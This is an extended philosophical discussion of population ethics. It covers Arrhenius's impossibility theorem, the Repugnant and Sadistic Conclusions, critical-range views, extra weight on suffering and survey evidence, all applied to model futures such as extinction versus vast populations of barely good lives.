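One might conclude from the theorem that there is no fact about which of two futures is better. Arrhenius goes some way towards a sceptical conclusion. The theorem shows that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, so if justification requires consistency, it seems that nobody can justify any moral theory. Jeff McMahan has written that problems in population ethics seem to pose "the greatest challenge to realism in ethics", the view that there are objective moral facts. Shelly Kagan suggested to Temkin that the inconsistencies would be easier to accept if morality were only a tool, because the best tool might be an inconsistent one. Neither gave up realism for this reason.

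If no future is better than any other, someone choosing which catastrophe to work against has no reason to think one is more important to prevent than another. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that the theorems do not support such conclusions.

According to the sceptical argument, people came to believe the conditions under ideal circumstances, after careful thought, so if even these beliefs conflict, moral intuitions are unreliable in general. Moberger compares two cases of conflict. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent, people would rightly stop trusting their sense of arithmetic, because the grounds for each belief seem conclusive. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet they are an extremely reliable guide to any particular ticket.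 This conflict is not alarming, because everyone knows in advance that the grounds for each belief are inconclusive.

Moberger thinks that the conditions of population ethics are more like beliefs about lottery tickets. They are principles about all possible populations, so each might be nearly true but fail in some strange case. Newton's mechanics failed in this way, and physicists did not start to doubt that apples fall. The conditions are also not equally secure. Weak Quality Addition is incompatible with the total view, which quite a few population ethicists hold, and nobody would be astonished to learn that they were right. One could use the other four conditions as premises in an argument against Weak Quality Addition. Carlson, by contrast, finds giving it up very implausible, so philosophers disagree about which condition is the weakest. The sceptical argument needs all the conditions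 to seem beyond question, and this disagreement suggests that not all of them do.

Moberger adds that philosophy is full of similar conflicts. For example, free will seems incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, moral responsibility seems to require free will, and it seems obvious that some people are responsible for what they do. These claims cannot all be true, but few philosophers infer that every intuition about responsibility is worthless.

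Christopher Cowie has offered a more specific argument against moral facts. He treats Arrhenius's conditions as part of the concept of goodness, just as having no corners is part of the concept of a circle. If the conditions conflict, nothing can be good, any more than a square can be round. Moberger replies that denying a true conceptual commitment should sound almost crazy, and that supporters of the total and average views do not sound crazy. Arrhenius has also suggested that inconsistency would be less worrying if moral judgments were attitudes rather than beliefs. Moberger thinks this looks like wishful thinking, because the fact that a view would be comforting is no evidence that it is true.

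Another reason not to conclude from the theorem that there are no facts about which populations are better is that, if betterness is transitive, the theorem requires giving up only one condition. Denying that any population is better than any other means giving up Egalitarian Dominance, the least controversial of the five, since a million people at 80 would then not be better than the same million at −100. It would be strange to accept that in order to avoid deciding, for example, whether Weak Quality Addition is false.

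But Moberger's reply supports judgments about ordinary populations better than the ones that matter here. Moberger's own example of a safe judgment compares Sweden today with Sweden during the Black Death. A principle that is nearly true must fail in some cases, and a future with 10¹⁵ lives is likely to be one of them, since, as Moberger notes, people may have trouble imagining large quantities and lives barely worth living. There may well be a fact about whether Good is better than Mixed, even if intuition is a poor guide to it.

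## An empty world or a vast population of lives barely worth living

Giving up one of Arrhenius's conditions has practical consequences when someone must choose between preventing Empty and preventing Crowded, in which 10¹⁵ new people all live at level 1. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) borrows two descriptions of such a life from Parfit. It might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agonies, or it might be uniformly dull, with assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

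The total view ranks Crowded first, then Good, then Empty, because Crowded has so many lives at level 1 that its total welfare is 12.5 times Good's. Ranking Crowded above Good is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who accepts it should welcome replacing Good with Crowded, as a gain more than eleven times as large as the loss from extinction.

The average view and the critical-level view rank the futures, from best to worst, as Good, Empty, Crowded, because lives at level 1 are below both the past average of 10 and the critical level of 5. Both views therefore rank extinction above Crowded, although everyone in Crowded has a life worth living. If people in the Common past had averaged 0.5, the same new lives would have raised the average, and the average view would have ranked Crowded above Empty. On negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view, all three futures tie.

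None of these theories gives the order Good, Crowded, Empty, which many people would probably prefer. Lexical Totalism does, if excellent lives contain higher goods that lives at level 1 lack. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, raises another difficulty besides the one about risk. Unless lexical views allow widespread incomparability, they imply that somewhere on the scale a single good life is better than any number of slightly worse but still good ones. Thornley thinks this is about as bad as the corresponding problem for views on which enough good lives can outweigh anything. Those views need a boundary so sharp that adding two hangnails' worth of pain to a long, turbulent life can change it from improving the world to making it worse.

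### The Sadistic Conclusion

The critical-level and average views, which rank Empty above Crowded, also rank Torment, in which 10⁹ people live at −100, above Crowded. With a critical level of 5, Torment has a value of −1.05 × 10¹¹ and Crowded −4 × 10¹⁵. On the average view, Torment scores 8.9 and Crowded 1.0. Both theories therefore have the unwelcome consequence of favouring a future in which every new life is terrible over one in which every new life is worth living.

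Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. If the original people are unaffected, "it can be better to add people with negative welfare rather than positive welfare". Formally, let A be a population with positive welfare, B a population with negative welfare and C a background population. The conclusion holds if, for some such populations, B and C together are better than A and C together. Here A is the new people in Crowded, B is the new people in Torment, and C is the Common past. For this to happen on the critical-level view, A has to be larger than B, because a life above 0 falls less far short of the critical level than a life below 0. A terrible life lowers the total by 105 units and a life at level 1 lowers it by 4, so about 26 lives at level 1 do as much harm as one terrible life.

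The critical-level view also implies what Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which is that however many people suffer, and however badly, some population of people with lives worth living would be worse. Crowded already ranks below a version of Torment with 38 trillion victims. The average view sets a limit in this case, because no number of lives at level 1 can bring the average below 1. Ten times as many people in Torment would bring the average down to 0.

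But the average view can also count excellent lives as worse than terrible ones. If the Common past had averaged 90, Good would score 80.9 and Torment 88.1, because a trillion lives at level 80 would dilute the average more than a billion at −100. Variable value theories have similar results even in tiny populations. In the version proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, the value of n people is their average welfare multiplied by

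f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

where k is between 0 and 1. Arrhenius takes k as 0.9 and starts with one person at level 100. Adding two people at level 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, grants that some people may find a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion too strong, since it prevents even a single slightly bad life from being better than a multitude of barely good ones. Someone convinced that Crowded is much worse than Empty has a reason to agree. A single life at −1 seems only slightly worse than no life at all, so it should be better than Crowded. This defence of the Sadistic Conclusion is weaker when the alternative to Crowded is a billion lives at −100.

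Critical-level views also imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion at a higher welfare level, since more than 7.5 × 10¹³ lives at level 6 would be better than Good. Thornley sharpens the point with two kinds of life, one just above the critical level and one just below it, which differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. On these views, enough lives of the better kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the worse kind are worse than any population of awful lives.

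### Critical ranges and greedy neutrality

There may be no exact level at which a new life starts to improve the world. Plausibly, there is a range of lives whose addition makes things neither better nor worse. Some populations of different sizes also seem incomparable. Thornley compares ten wonderful lives with a hundred very good ones. If neither population seems better, they still don't seem equally good, because slightly improving the hundred lives would then make that population better than the other, and it doesn't seem to.

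Critical-range views make room for both thoughts. Take every critical level q from 0 to 5 and calculate the value of each population as

Value at q = sum of (w − q) over all lives

One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every level q in the range. Crowded's value exceeds Empty's by 10¹⁵ × (1 − q), which is positive when q is below 1 and negative when q is above 1, so neither future is better. They aren't equally good either. If they were, any improvement to Crowded would make it better than Empty, but raising everyone in Crowded to 1.1 still leaves its value below Empty's when q is above 1.1.

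| Futures compared | Levels at which the first has the higher value | Result with a range from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and Empty | all | Good is better |
| Crowded and Empty | below 1 | neither is better |
| Crowded and Good | below about 0.92 | neither is better |
| Crowded and Torment | below just over 1 | neither is better |
| Mixed and Empty | below about 0.9 | neither is better |

This range avoids both conclusions, since Crowded is not better than Good and Torment is not better than Crowded. But Good is not better than Crowded either, nor is Crowded better than Torment, so population axiology would not help someone choose between these futures.

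Arrhenius doubts that incomparability is a satisfactory solution. If welfare is all that counts and we can compare it between people, it is unclear why a population of excellent lives should be incomparable with one of barely good lives. Incomparability would make sense if the comparisons involved values that cannot be weighed against each other, such as liberty and welfare, but they involve only welfare.

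Broome raised another objection in *Weighing Lives* (2004), which Thornley explains with an example. One person lives at level 20. Suppose their welfare falls to 19 and a new person is added at level 2. The first change is bad and the second is supposed to be neutral, so together they should be bad. But the value rises from 20 to 21 when q is 0 and falls from 15 to 11 when q is 5. Because these results conflict, the new situation is not worse. Taking another unit from the first person and adding another person at level 2 has the same effect, and this can continue until the first person's life is dreadful. Broome calls such neutrality greedy because adding supposedly neutral lives can cancel out the badness of other changes.

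Mixed shows how much badness they can swallow. Its value at q is

10¹⁵ × (1 − q) + 10¹² × (−100 − q) = 9 × 10¹⁴ − 1.001 × 10¹⁵ × q

which is above 0 as long as q is below about 0.9. Mixed is therefore not worse than Empty, even though it contains 10¹² terrible lives. Without the 10¹⁵ people at level 1, it would be worse at every level in the range. Those people do nothing for the victims, and on this view adding them to an otherwise empty future is no improvement.

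Neutral lives can also stop good lives from making a future better. A future with all the new people of both Good and Crowded would not be better than Torment, or than Empty, since its value is below 0 when q is above about 1.08. Thornley proves a general result, called Maximal Greediness, in which the additional lives need contain nothing bad. Each could consist of a minute of dreamless sleep and a moment of happiness, yet enough of them would stop any population of wonderful lives from being better than a given population of awful ones. If the critical range is low enough to avoid this, enough lives of brief, mild suffering would instead stop the awful population from being worse than the wonderful one.

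Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson accept greedy neutrality. One defence is that "neutral" misleadingly suggests zero. A loss combined with something incomparable, unlike a loss combined with zero, need not make the outcome worse overall. If a career in law and a career in music are incomparable, a small pay cut for lawyers needn't make law the worse choice. This is plausible for small losses, but on a critical-range view, adding enough neutral lives can keep even an arbitrarily large loss from making the outcome worse.

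Raising the bottom of the range doesn't solve the problem. With a range from 2 to 5, Mixed would be worse than Empty, but Crowded would be worse than Torment at every level in the range, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. Lives at level 3 would also be as greedy as lives at level 1 were before.

Thornley instead proposes that the imprecision lies within lives. On this Imprecise Exchange Rates View, there are often no exact facts about how much of one good or bad makes up for another. Suppose a child may have jelly only after eating a hundred more peas. The jelly may be neither worth the peas nor not worth them, and removing one pea need not settle the matter. Whether Crowded is better than Empty would then depend on what life at level 1 is like. Crowded is better if such a life contains only mild pleasures, but the two futures may be incomparable if it contains great joys and great miseries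 that roughly balance. Thornley argues that the view avoids every form of sadism and the most troubling cases of repugnance and greediness.

### Whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion

Given these alternatives, some philosophers would rather rank Crowded above Good. The Mere Addition Paradox is one argument for this ranking. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) also argues that the opposing intuition is among those we should be most willing to revise, because several influences may distort it and because the theories designed to respect it have even less intuitive consequences.

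Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that the rival theories don't avoid the repugnant conclusion either. Economists usually define it as a comparison between two whole populations, with nobody else in existence. But every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died, so they allow an unaffected population on both sides of the comparison. They prove that a large class of theories, including the total view, the average view and variable value theories, then rank barely good lives above excellent ones in some cases, even when many terrible lives come with the barely good ones.

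In the model, this happens on the average view if the Common past contains 10¹⁵ people at level 0.5 instead of 10¹¹ at level 10. Good would then raise the average only to about 0.58, because it would add comparatively few people. Crowded would raise it to 0.75, and even Mixed would raise it to about 0.70, so the average view would rank both above Good.

This theorem does not apply to critical-level views, but Spears and Budolfson prove a second one in which existing people can receive the tiny benefits. With a critical level of 5, giving one extra unit of welfare to each of 10¹⁵ existing people is worth 10¹⁵, which is enough to make up for creating 10¹² terrible lives and forgoing all the lives in Good. Neither theorem covers negative utilitarianism or the asymmetric view. Both assume that people's identities make no difference, which is false on the asymmetric view. Negative utilitarianism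 violates other assumptions because it does not count making a good life better as an improvement.

Spears and Budolfson argue that if every plausible theory implies some repugnant conclusion, such conclusions can't help anyone choose between theories. This assumes that the new cases are as repugnant as Parfit's original. Sakamoto replies that the new cases need not be counterintuitive, and that many acceptable rankings don't satisfy the first theorem's assumptions about good and bad lives. The cases also differ in scope, because the total view ranks Crowded above Good whatever else exists, while the average view does so only against certain backgrounds, which don't include the model's Common past. A person could reasonably count this narrower scope as an advantage of the average view.

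In the same year, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They held that an adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The signatories included Broome, Greaves, Ord, Ng and Gustafsson, who support quite different theories. According to Spears (2021), some believe the conclusion, others are unsure but don't think it would matter much if it were true, and others think it makes no sense. They agreed only that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal.

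Readers of the summary objected that the statement offered little new argument and put pressure on people who disagreed. One pointed out that nobody had surveyed the rest of the field, so thirty equally prominent people might have signed a statement saying the opposite. Spears answered that the statement took a substantive position, and that such collaborations are common in work that combines population ethics and public policy. The signatories agreed for different reasons, so their number is better evidence that the question is open than that Crowded is better than Good.

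The case against the conclusion rests mainly on the judgment that no number of lives like those in Crowded could be better than many excellent ones. Defenders of the conclusion sometimes attribute this judgment to our inability to imagine huge numbers. Parfit (2016) replied that people don't need to imagine them. They can understand the claim that no number is large enough, just as they understand other claims about all numbers, and that is the claim they believe. This reply shows that the judgment is clear, but the judgment could still be false.

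Parfit also argued against people who dismiss the question because they think one outcome can be better than another only for particular people. On their view, a world in which everyone suffers would be no worse than a different world in which everyone has a very good life. Parfit called that another repugnant conclusion.

Parfit kept looking for a way to avoid the original conclusion, but he became less confident that its implausibility was enough to refute a theory. Spears and Budolfson quote a late paper in which he admitted that he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible. The judgment against Crowded is then evidence to weigh against the arguments for Crowded.

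### Rankings that avoid both conclusions

A theory can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion if it gives up something else. Theodore Sider constructed, but did not endorse, a theory that multiplies the highest positive welfare level by 1, the next by k, the next by k² and so on, and treats negative levels in the same way, starting with the worst. It ranks Good first, then Crowded, Empty and Torment. But it favours the best-off. If k is 0.5, two people at level 50 have a value of 75, while one at 60 and one at 35 have a value of 77.5, even though their total welfare is lower and unequally shared. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking that avoids both conclusions must either sometimes prefer an unequal population to an equal one with higher average welfare, or break one of three modest principles about adding and comparing lives.

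Sakamoto proposes two rankings that avoid both conclusions without favouring the best-off. Both treat everyone alike, rank an outcome higher if someone gains and nobody loses, and never rank it lower after an even transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. In the first, the value of a population is the sum of two terms. One rises with total welfare but has an upper limit. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which counts as 0 if even one person is at or below 0. This ranking violates the principle that large enough gains to others can make up for adding a neutral life. In Sakamoto's example, one person at level 0 joins a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people, which reduces the geometric mean to 0 however happy the others are.

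Counting past lives makes this ranking even less attractive. If anyone in the Common past had a life at or below 0, the geometric mean is 0 in every future and only the term for total welfare remains. Crowded then ranks above Good, as it does on the total view.

Sakamoto's second ranking gives up continuity, the requirement that tiny changes in welfare not cause sudden reversals. It first compares populations by their negative lives and uses positive lives only to break ties, with a formula that behaves like the average view for large populations. It ranks the futures Good, Empty, Crowded, Torment. But adding one life with welfare slightly below 0 makes things worse no matter how much everyone else gains. Sakamoto regards both rankings as unacceptable.

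Sakamoto also considers stronger requirements, such as avoiding the "weak repugnant conclusion". This is the claim that, for some fixed welfare level, any population of good lives is worse than a large enough population at that level, as happens just above a critical level. He finds that avoiding this conclusion while keeping continuity and the other standard principles requires giving up independence. Independence says that if one group of people would be better than another on its own, adding the first group to any background population is better than adding the second.

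The stepwise rankings of Sakamoto and Mori (2021), in *A Class of Acceptable and Practical Social Welfare Orderings with Variable Population*, make that sacrifice. They order people from worst-off to best-off, divide them into equal shares, and add up values that depend on each share's place in the order. The worst-off 1% of a hundred people therefore counts as much as the worst-off 1% of ten thousand, and copying two populations the same number of times never changes which is better. A more general version also accounts for population size.

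Since a person's place in the line depends on how everyone else fares, people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option ranks higher. The discovery of a long-dead civilisation in another galaxy could reverse the order of two futures on Earth. Sakamoto proves that if a ranking allows this, but is continuous and counts any gain at no one's expense as an improvement, it must sometimes rank adding the worse of two groups above adding the better one, which is a weaker relative of the Sadistic Conclusion.

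## Happiness for many with torment for some

Mixed contains all the barely good lives of Crowded plus a trillion lives at level −100. The total view gives it a value of 9 × 10¹⁴, more than eleven times that of Good, and so ranks Mixed first, Good second and Empty last. On this view, replacing a trillion excellent lives with a trillion terrible ones would be an improvement if 10¹⁵ lives at level 1 were also added.

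This is an instance of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, the terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living are better. The total view implies this, since a population with T people at −100 is better than one with G people at 80 if it also has more than 80 × G + 100 × T people at level 1. For Good and Mixed, that threshold is 1.8 × 10¹⁴, and Mixed has more than five times that many people at level 1. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to the view he favours.

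The critical-level and average views rank Mixed below both Good and Empty, but the torment contributes little to that ranking. With a critical level of 5, the terrible lives account for less than 3% of Mixed's negative value, and the lives at level 1 account for the rest. Removing every terrible life would raise Mixed's average only from 0.9 to 1.0. Someone who ranks Mixed last because of what happens to its victims needs a theory that gives more weight to suffering itself.

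### Extra weight on suffering

One such theory keeps adding up welfare but counts suffering for more. If each terrible life counts k times as much as on the total view, then

Value of Mixed = 10¹⁵ − k × 10¹⁴

Good and Empty contain no new lives below 0, so their values stay the same.

| Weight k | Value of Mixed | Ranking | Lives at 1 that Mixed would need to tie with Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | Mixed, Good, Empty | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
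| 9.2 | 8 × 10¹³ | Mixed and Good tie, then Empty | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0 | Good, then Mixed and Empty tie | 1.08 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | −9.9 × 10¹⁶ | Good, Empty, Mixed | about 10¹⁷ |

A weight above 10 therefore gives the ranking that most people would probably want, but only for a population of this size. With a weight of a million, a future with the same trillion victims and a little over 10²⁰ people at level 1 would still be better than Good. For any finite weight, a large enough population at level 1 has the same result, so extra weight only raises the number of people needed to reach the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

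### The weights people give in surveys

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, several of which bear on how large the weight should be. The first had 474 American participants in two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of happy people needed for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. Their mean answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group answered the same question about the share of happy time within each person's life, and their mean answer was 75.0%.

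Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love. In another experiment, the researchers therefore told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The mean answer fell but was still about 62% for people and 60% for time, so some of the extra weight seems to be a moral judgment about suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, giving suffering almost no extra weight.

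Another experiment, with 356 people, comes close to the choice between Mixed and Empty. Its scale ran from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 standing for very mild unhappiness and very mild happiness. The last column here shows what the total view would require if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Mean share of happy people required | Share required on the total view |
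|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | over 99% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | over 50% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | over 1% |

In Mixed, 99.9% of the new people live at level 1 and the rest at −100. The mean answer in the second row implies that Mixed is comfortably better than Empty. Participants asked for less happiness than the total view requires in that row, but more in the other three. They responded to intensity, but far less than the scale implies they should, so their answers don't support a stable exchange rate.

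*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* (Reinstein) reports two reviews that give more reasons for caution. Stijn Bruers pointed out that the researchers asked only when a world becomes positive overall. If people would also want a large majority to be unhappy before calling a world negative, they may weigh happiness and suffering equally and regard a wide range of worlds as neither positive nor negative. The other, anonymous reviewer objected that an average of conflicting moral positions may not be a position anyone holds, and noted that fewer than half the participants in a later experiment recognised that two populations had the same total happiness.

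A question about percentages is also a poor way to find people who think that nothing could compensate for torture. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* proposes asking for a number instead, such as how many people would have to live in a utopia for a world to be worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman that used a similar question, with only 14 participants. They could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and gave others intense pleasure. All of them refused, and when the researchers asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said that no number would be enough. But the researchers asked what participants would do, and someone may refuse to torture a stranger without thinking that the outcome would be worse.

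Newer work has not settled the matter. Reinstein searched for direct follow-ups and found none. *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* had 115 British adults divide resources that determined the health and existence of two groups. Nearly all (98.7%) gave priority to the worst-off at some cost to overall health, and the largest share of participants (39.2%) favoured the total over the average. The results show concern for people in poor health but don't measure how much happiness makes up for torment. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* takes the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found and applies it to life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, which makes the world's total negative. That calculation treats Caviola and colleagues' survey answers as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, which they do not seem to be.

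The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes from the same experiments that ordinary views favour work against futures with many miserable beings. The averages alone don't support this for a future like Mixed, since even a weight of 3 would leave its value at 7 × 10¹⁴, far above Good's. An earlier study by Spears, also described by Caviola and colleagues, offers better support. In it, 69% of participants preferred a smaller population of bad lives to a larger one, but only 35% preferred a larger population of good lives to a smaller one. So people may care more about the number of bad lives than about the number of good ones. Surveys like these can test a philosopher's claim that nearly everyone finds some premise intuitive, but they can't show that the premise is true.

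### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

Some philosophers think that no numerical weight on suffering, however large, is enough. Strict negative utilitarianism is the simplest such theory, but it ranks Good and Empty equally. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism avoids this by holding that good lives improve the world and can make up for ordinary suffering. But if the suffering in a life is bad enough to reach a certain threshold, adding that life makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it. With the threshold at −100, the theory ranks Good first, Empty second and Mixed third, and adding more people at level 1 can't change this.

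Supporters argue for such views in several ways. One essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) denies that suffering has a positive counterpart that could cancel it out. Another argument is that happiness can compensate for suffering only within one life. The website Socrethics describes a version of negative utilitarianism on which one person's happiness cannot make up for another's suffering. The victims in Mixed, after all, get nothing from everyone else's lives. Caviola and colleagues' participants did not seem to make this distinction, since they required the same proportion of happiness across people as within a life.

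Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is perhaps the best-known appeal to intuition. A city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that our sympathy for them shows that the city is worse than nothing. Leaving doesn't help the child, and those who go seem to be refusing to take part in a wrong, which they could do even if they thought the outcome was good overall. Mogensen imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would somehow destroy that happiness. He then no longer has the intuition that the outcome is worse than nothing. Jamie Mayerfeld, who discusses an older version of the example, reports that he still has the intuition after a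 similar change.

Mogensen offers a more formal argument for the threshold view, without endorsing its conclusion. The first of its two main premises is that some number of lives at −100, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives at −1. The second is that adding excellent lives to a population, however many, makes things worse than adding nobody if enough lives at −1 are added too. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that betterness is transitive, and that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on people it doesn't affect.

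The argument then takes three steps.

1. A single life at −100 is worse than any number at −1. Otherwise one such life would be at least as good as some number k of lives at −1. Repeating the exchange ten billion times would make ten billion lives at −100 at least as good as k times ten billion at −1, contrary to the first premise.
2. By the second premise, a trillion excellent lives together with enough lives at −1 are worse than no new lives.
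3. Replacing all those lives at −1 with one life at −100 makes things worse still. So a trillion excellent lives and one terrible life are worse than no new lives, and the same reasoning works for any number of excellent lives.

The total view avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise, because it ranks more than a hundred lives at −1 as worse than one at −100. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps much less. The conclusion then concerns ten billion terrible lives instead of one, but Mogensen cites an estimate that 10²⁸ people may live in the future. To expect fewer than ten billion terrible lives among them, we would have to put each person's risk of such a life below one in 10¹⁸.

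The remaining option is to reject the second premise, as Lexical Totalism does. With the same pairs of higher and lower goods as before, Good totals (10¹², 0), Empty (0, 0) and Mixed (−10¹², 10¹⁵). Lexical Totalism therefore ranks Good first, Empty second and Mixed third, as the threshold view does, but it allows excellent lives to compensate for terrible ones. The drawback is that, if a life at −1 is (0, −1), one excellent life makes up for all 10¹³ lives in Bleak. Mogensen mentions a revised version by Jacob Nebel that requires a larger difference in higher goods before they take priority. The problem with tiny risks, described above, is still a strong reason to doubt the simple version.

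Mogensen thinks the second premise may also decide whether the present world is good on balance. Roughly 10¹⁶ ants are alive, and American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. If many animals' lives are slightly worse than nothing, their combined badness could outweigh all human happiness on the total view, but on Lexical Totalism the best human lives might outweigh any number of such lives.

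### The objection that an empty world would be better

The threshold view gives an appealing ranking of the model futures partly because no one in Good has a terrible life. Suppose that 1% of its trillion people lived at −100 instead of 80. The total view would value this future at 7.82 × 10¹³, about 98% of the original. Suffering would need a weight of more than 79 to bring it below Empty, but the threshold view already ranks it there. Even if only one person in a billion had a terrible life, there would be a thousand such people, and the threshold view would still rank Empty higher. It would do the same for nearly any realistic future with a large population.

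R. N. Smart raised a version of the objection against negative utilitarianism in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using it would minimise suffering, since everyone who lived on would suffer at least a little. Many philosophers regard this objection as decisive.

Knutsson replies that killing every human being would not necessarily minimise suffering, because animals would remain. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, agrees and adds that an engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species. But the objection still applies to the extinction of all sentient life, which is closer to what Empty represents.

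Supporters of the threshold view can also set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live below it. This makes the view less alarming but also less useful, because it then gives no special importance to most of the terrible lives that people fear. Or they can point out that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine what anyone should do. There may be strong reasons not to kill, and reasons to conserve humanity, that don't depend on population axiology. That is a good reply to the case of Smart's weapon, which involves killing everyone, but it doesn't help someone who must decide whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on preventing torment. For that person, the ranking of Empty above the flawed version of Good is still hard to accept.

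Defenders can answer that their critics' views have an equally bad implication. Anyone who lets happiness outweigh torment at a fixed rate must prefer Mixed, or a larger version of it, to Good. This is a fair reply to the total view but not to Lexical Totalism, which avoids both results.

### Whether the asymmetry makes survival bad

Nils Holtug and others have argued that the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones favours extinction too, because if humanity continues, some people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest will not count. The model's simple formula has this consequence.

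Mogensen argues that the asymmetry itself does not imply that adding a bad life and a good one together always makes things worse. Holtug's argument assumes that a bad change and a neutral change always add up to a bad one. This assumption fails on subtler versions of the asymmetry, where neutrality is "greedy", as it is on critical-range views, meaning that a neutral change can cancel out the badness of another change. Suppose that one person lives at level 5, and that adding two people at level 1 would make things neither better nor worse. Adding one person at −1 and another at 5 would be better than adding those two, since one loses 2 units and the other gains 4. An outcome that is better than the neutral addition cannot be worse than the original, so adding a bad life and a good one together need not make things worse.

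The same reasoning could show that Mixed is not worse than Empty, but only with a much more doubtful step. We first add all the new people in Mixed at level 0.1, which is neutral. We then raise 10¹⁵ of them to level 1 and lower the other 10¹² to −100. The total gains are about nine times the losses. If this second change is an improvement, Mixed is not worse than Empty. But someone drawn to the asymmetry by concern for suffering could deny that gains of 0.9 each make up for a trillion terrible lives. Mogensen's argument shows that the asymmetry doesn't by itself imply that survival is bad, but it leaves open how much suffering good lives can neutralise.

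The asymmetry also makes it hard for survival to be good. In the earlier example of one person at level 5, adding a second person at level 5 is neutral. That outcome is better than one in which the first person has 6 and the second has 1, because it is equal and has a higher total. The unequal outcome therefore cannot be better than the original, even though the first person gains and the second has a life worth living. Adding future people might also cancel any other value in continuing humanity, such as preserving what people have built.

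Mogensen finds the same hidden assumption in David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar holds that the pain in a life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, but the pleasure is no advantage. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, with level 1 in each of two periods, is no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than the mild life, so it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain.

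The asymmetry may also be less widely shared than philosophers suppose. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the mean was 5.06 for a new person at +100 and 3.08 for one at −100. These means are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. They also report an earlier study by Spears, in which only 15% of participants thought that a child's expected misery was relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child but expected happiness was not. Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding, because people might answer differently if they saw more options or knew that the alternative led to a repugnant conclusion.

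### What these views imply for priorities

Writers on the long-term future call values downside-focused if acting on them mainly means making very bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly means making very good outcomes more likely. Which label applies depends partly on empirical facts. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could be downside-focused if torment were much easier to prevent than happiness is to create, and someone who gives suffering a modest extra weight could be upside-focused if they expected the future to be good enough.

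Someone who adds up welfare would put preventing extinction first, because replacing Empty with the flawed version of Good gains 7.82 × 10¹³, while turning its terrible lives into excellent ones gains only another 1.8 × 10¹². Someone who counts only terrible lives would focus more on Mixed, which has a trillion of them, compared with ten billion in the flawed version of Good. If each future had a 10% chance of happening, removing all the terrible lives from the flawed version of Good would prevent a billion of them on average. Cutting the chance of Mixed by one percentage point, in favour of a future without terrible lives, would prevent ten billion.

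On downside-focused values, there is little reason to work on preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war, and such work may even be harmful, since only a surviving civilisation can spread suffering beyond the Earth. But these disasters might only delay expansion into space, and the survivors might rebuild a crueller or less stable society. In that case, preventing the disaster could also reduce suffering.

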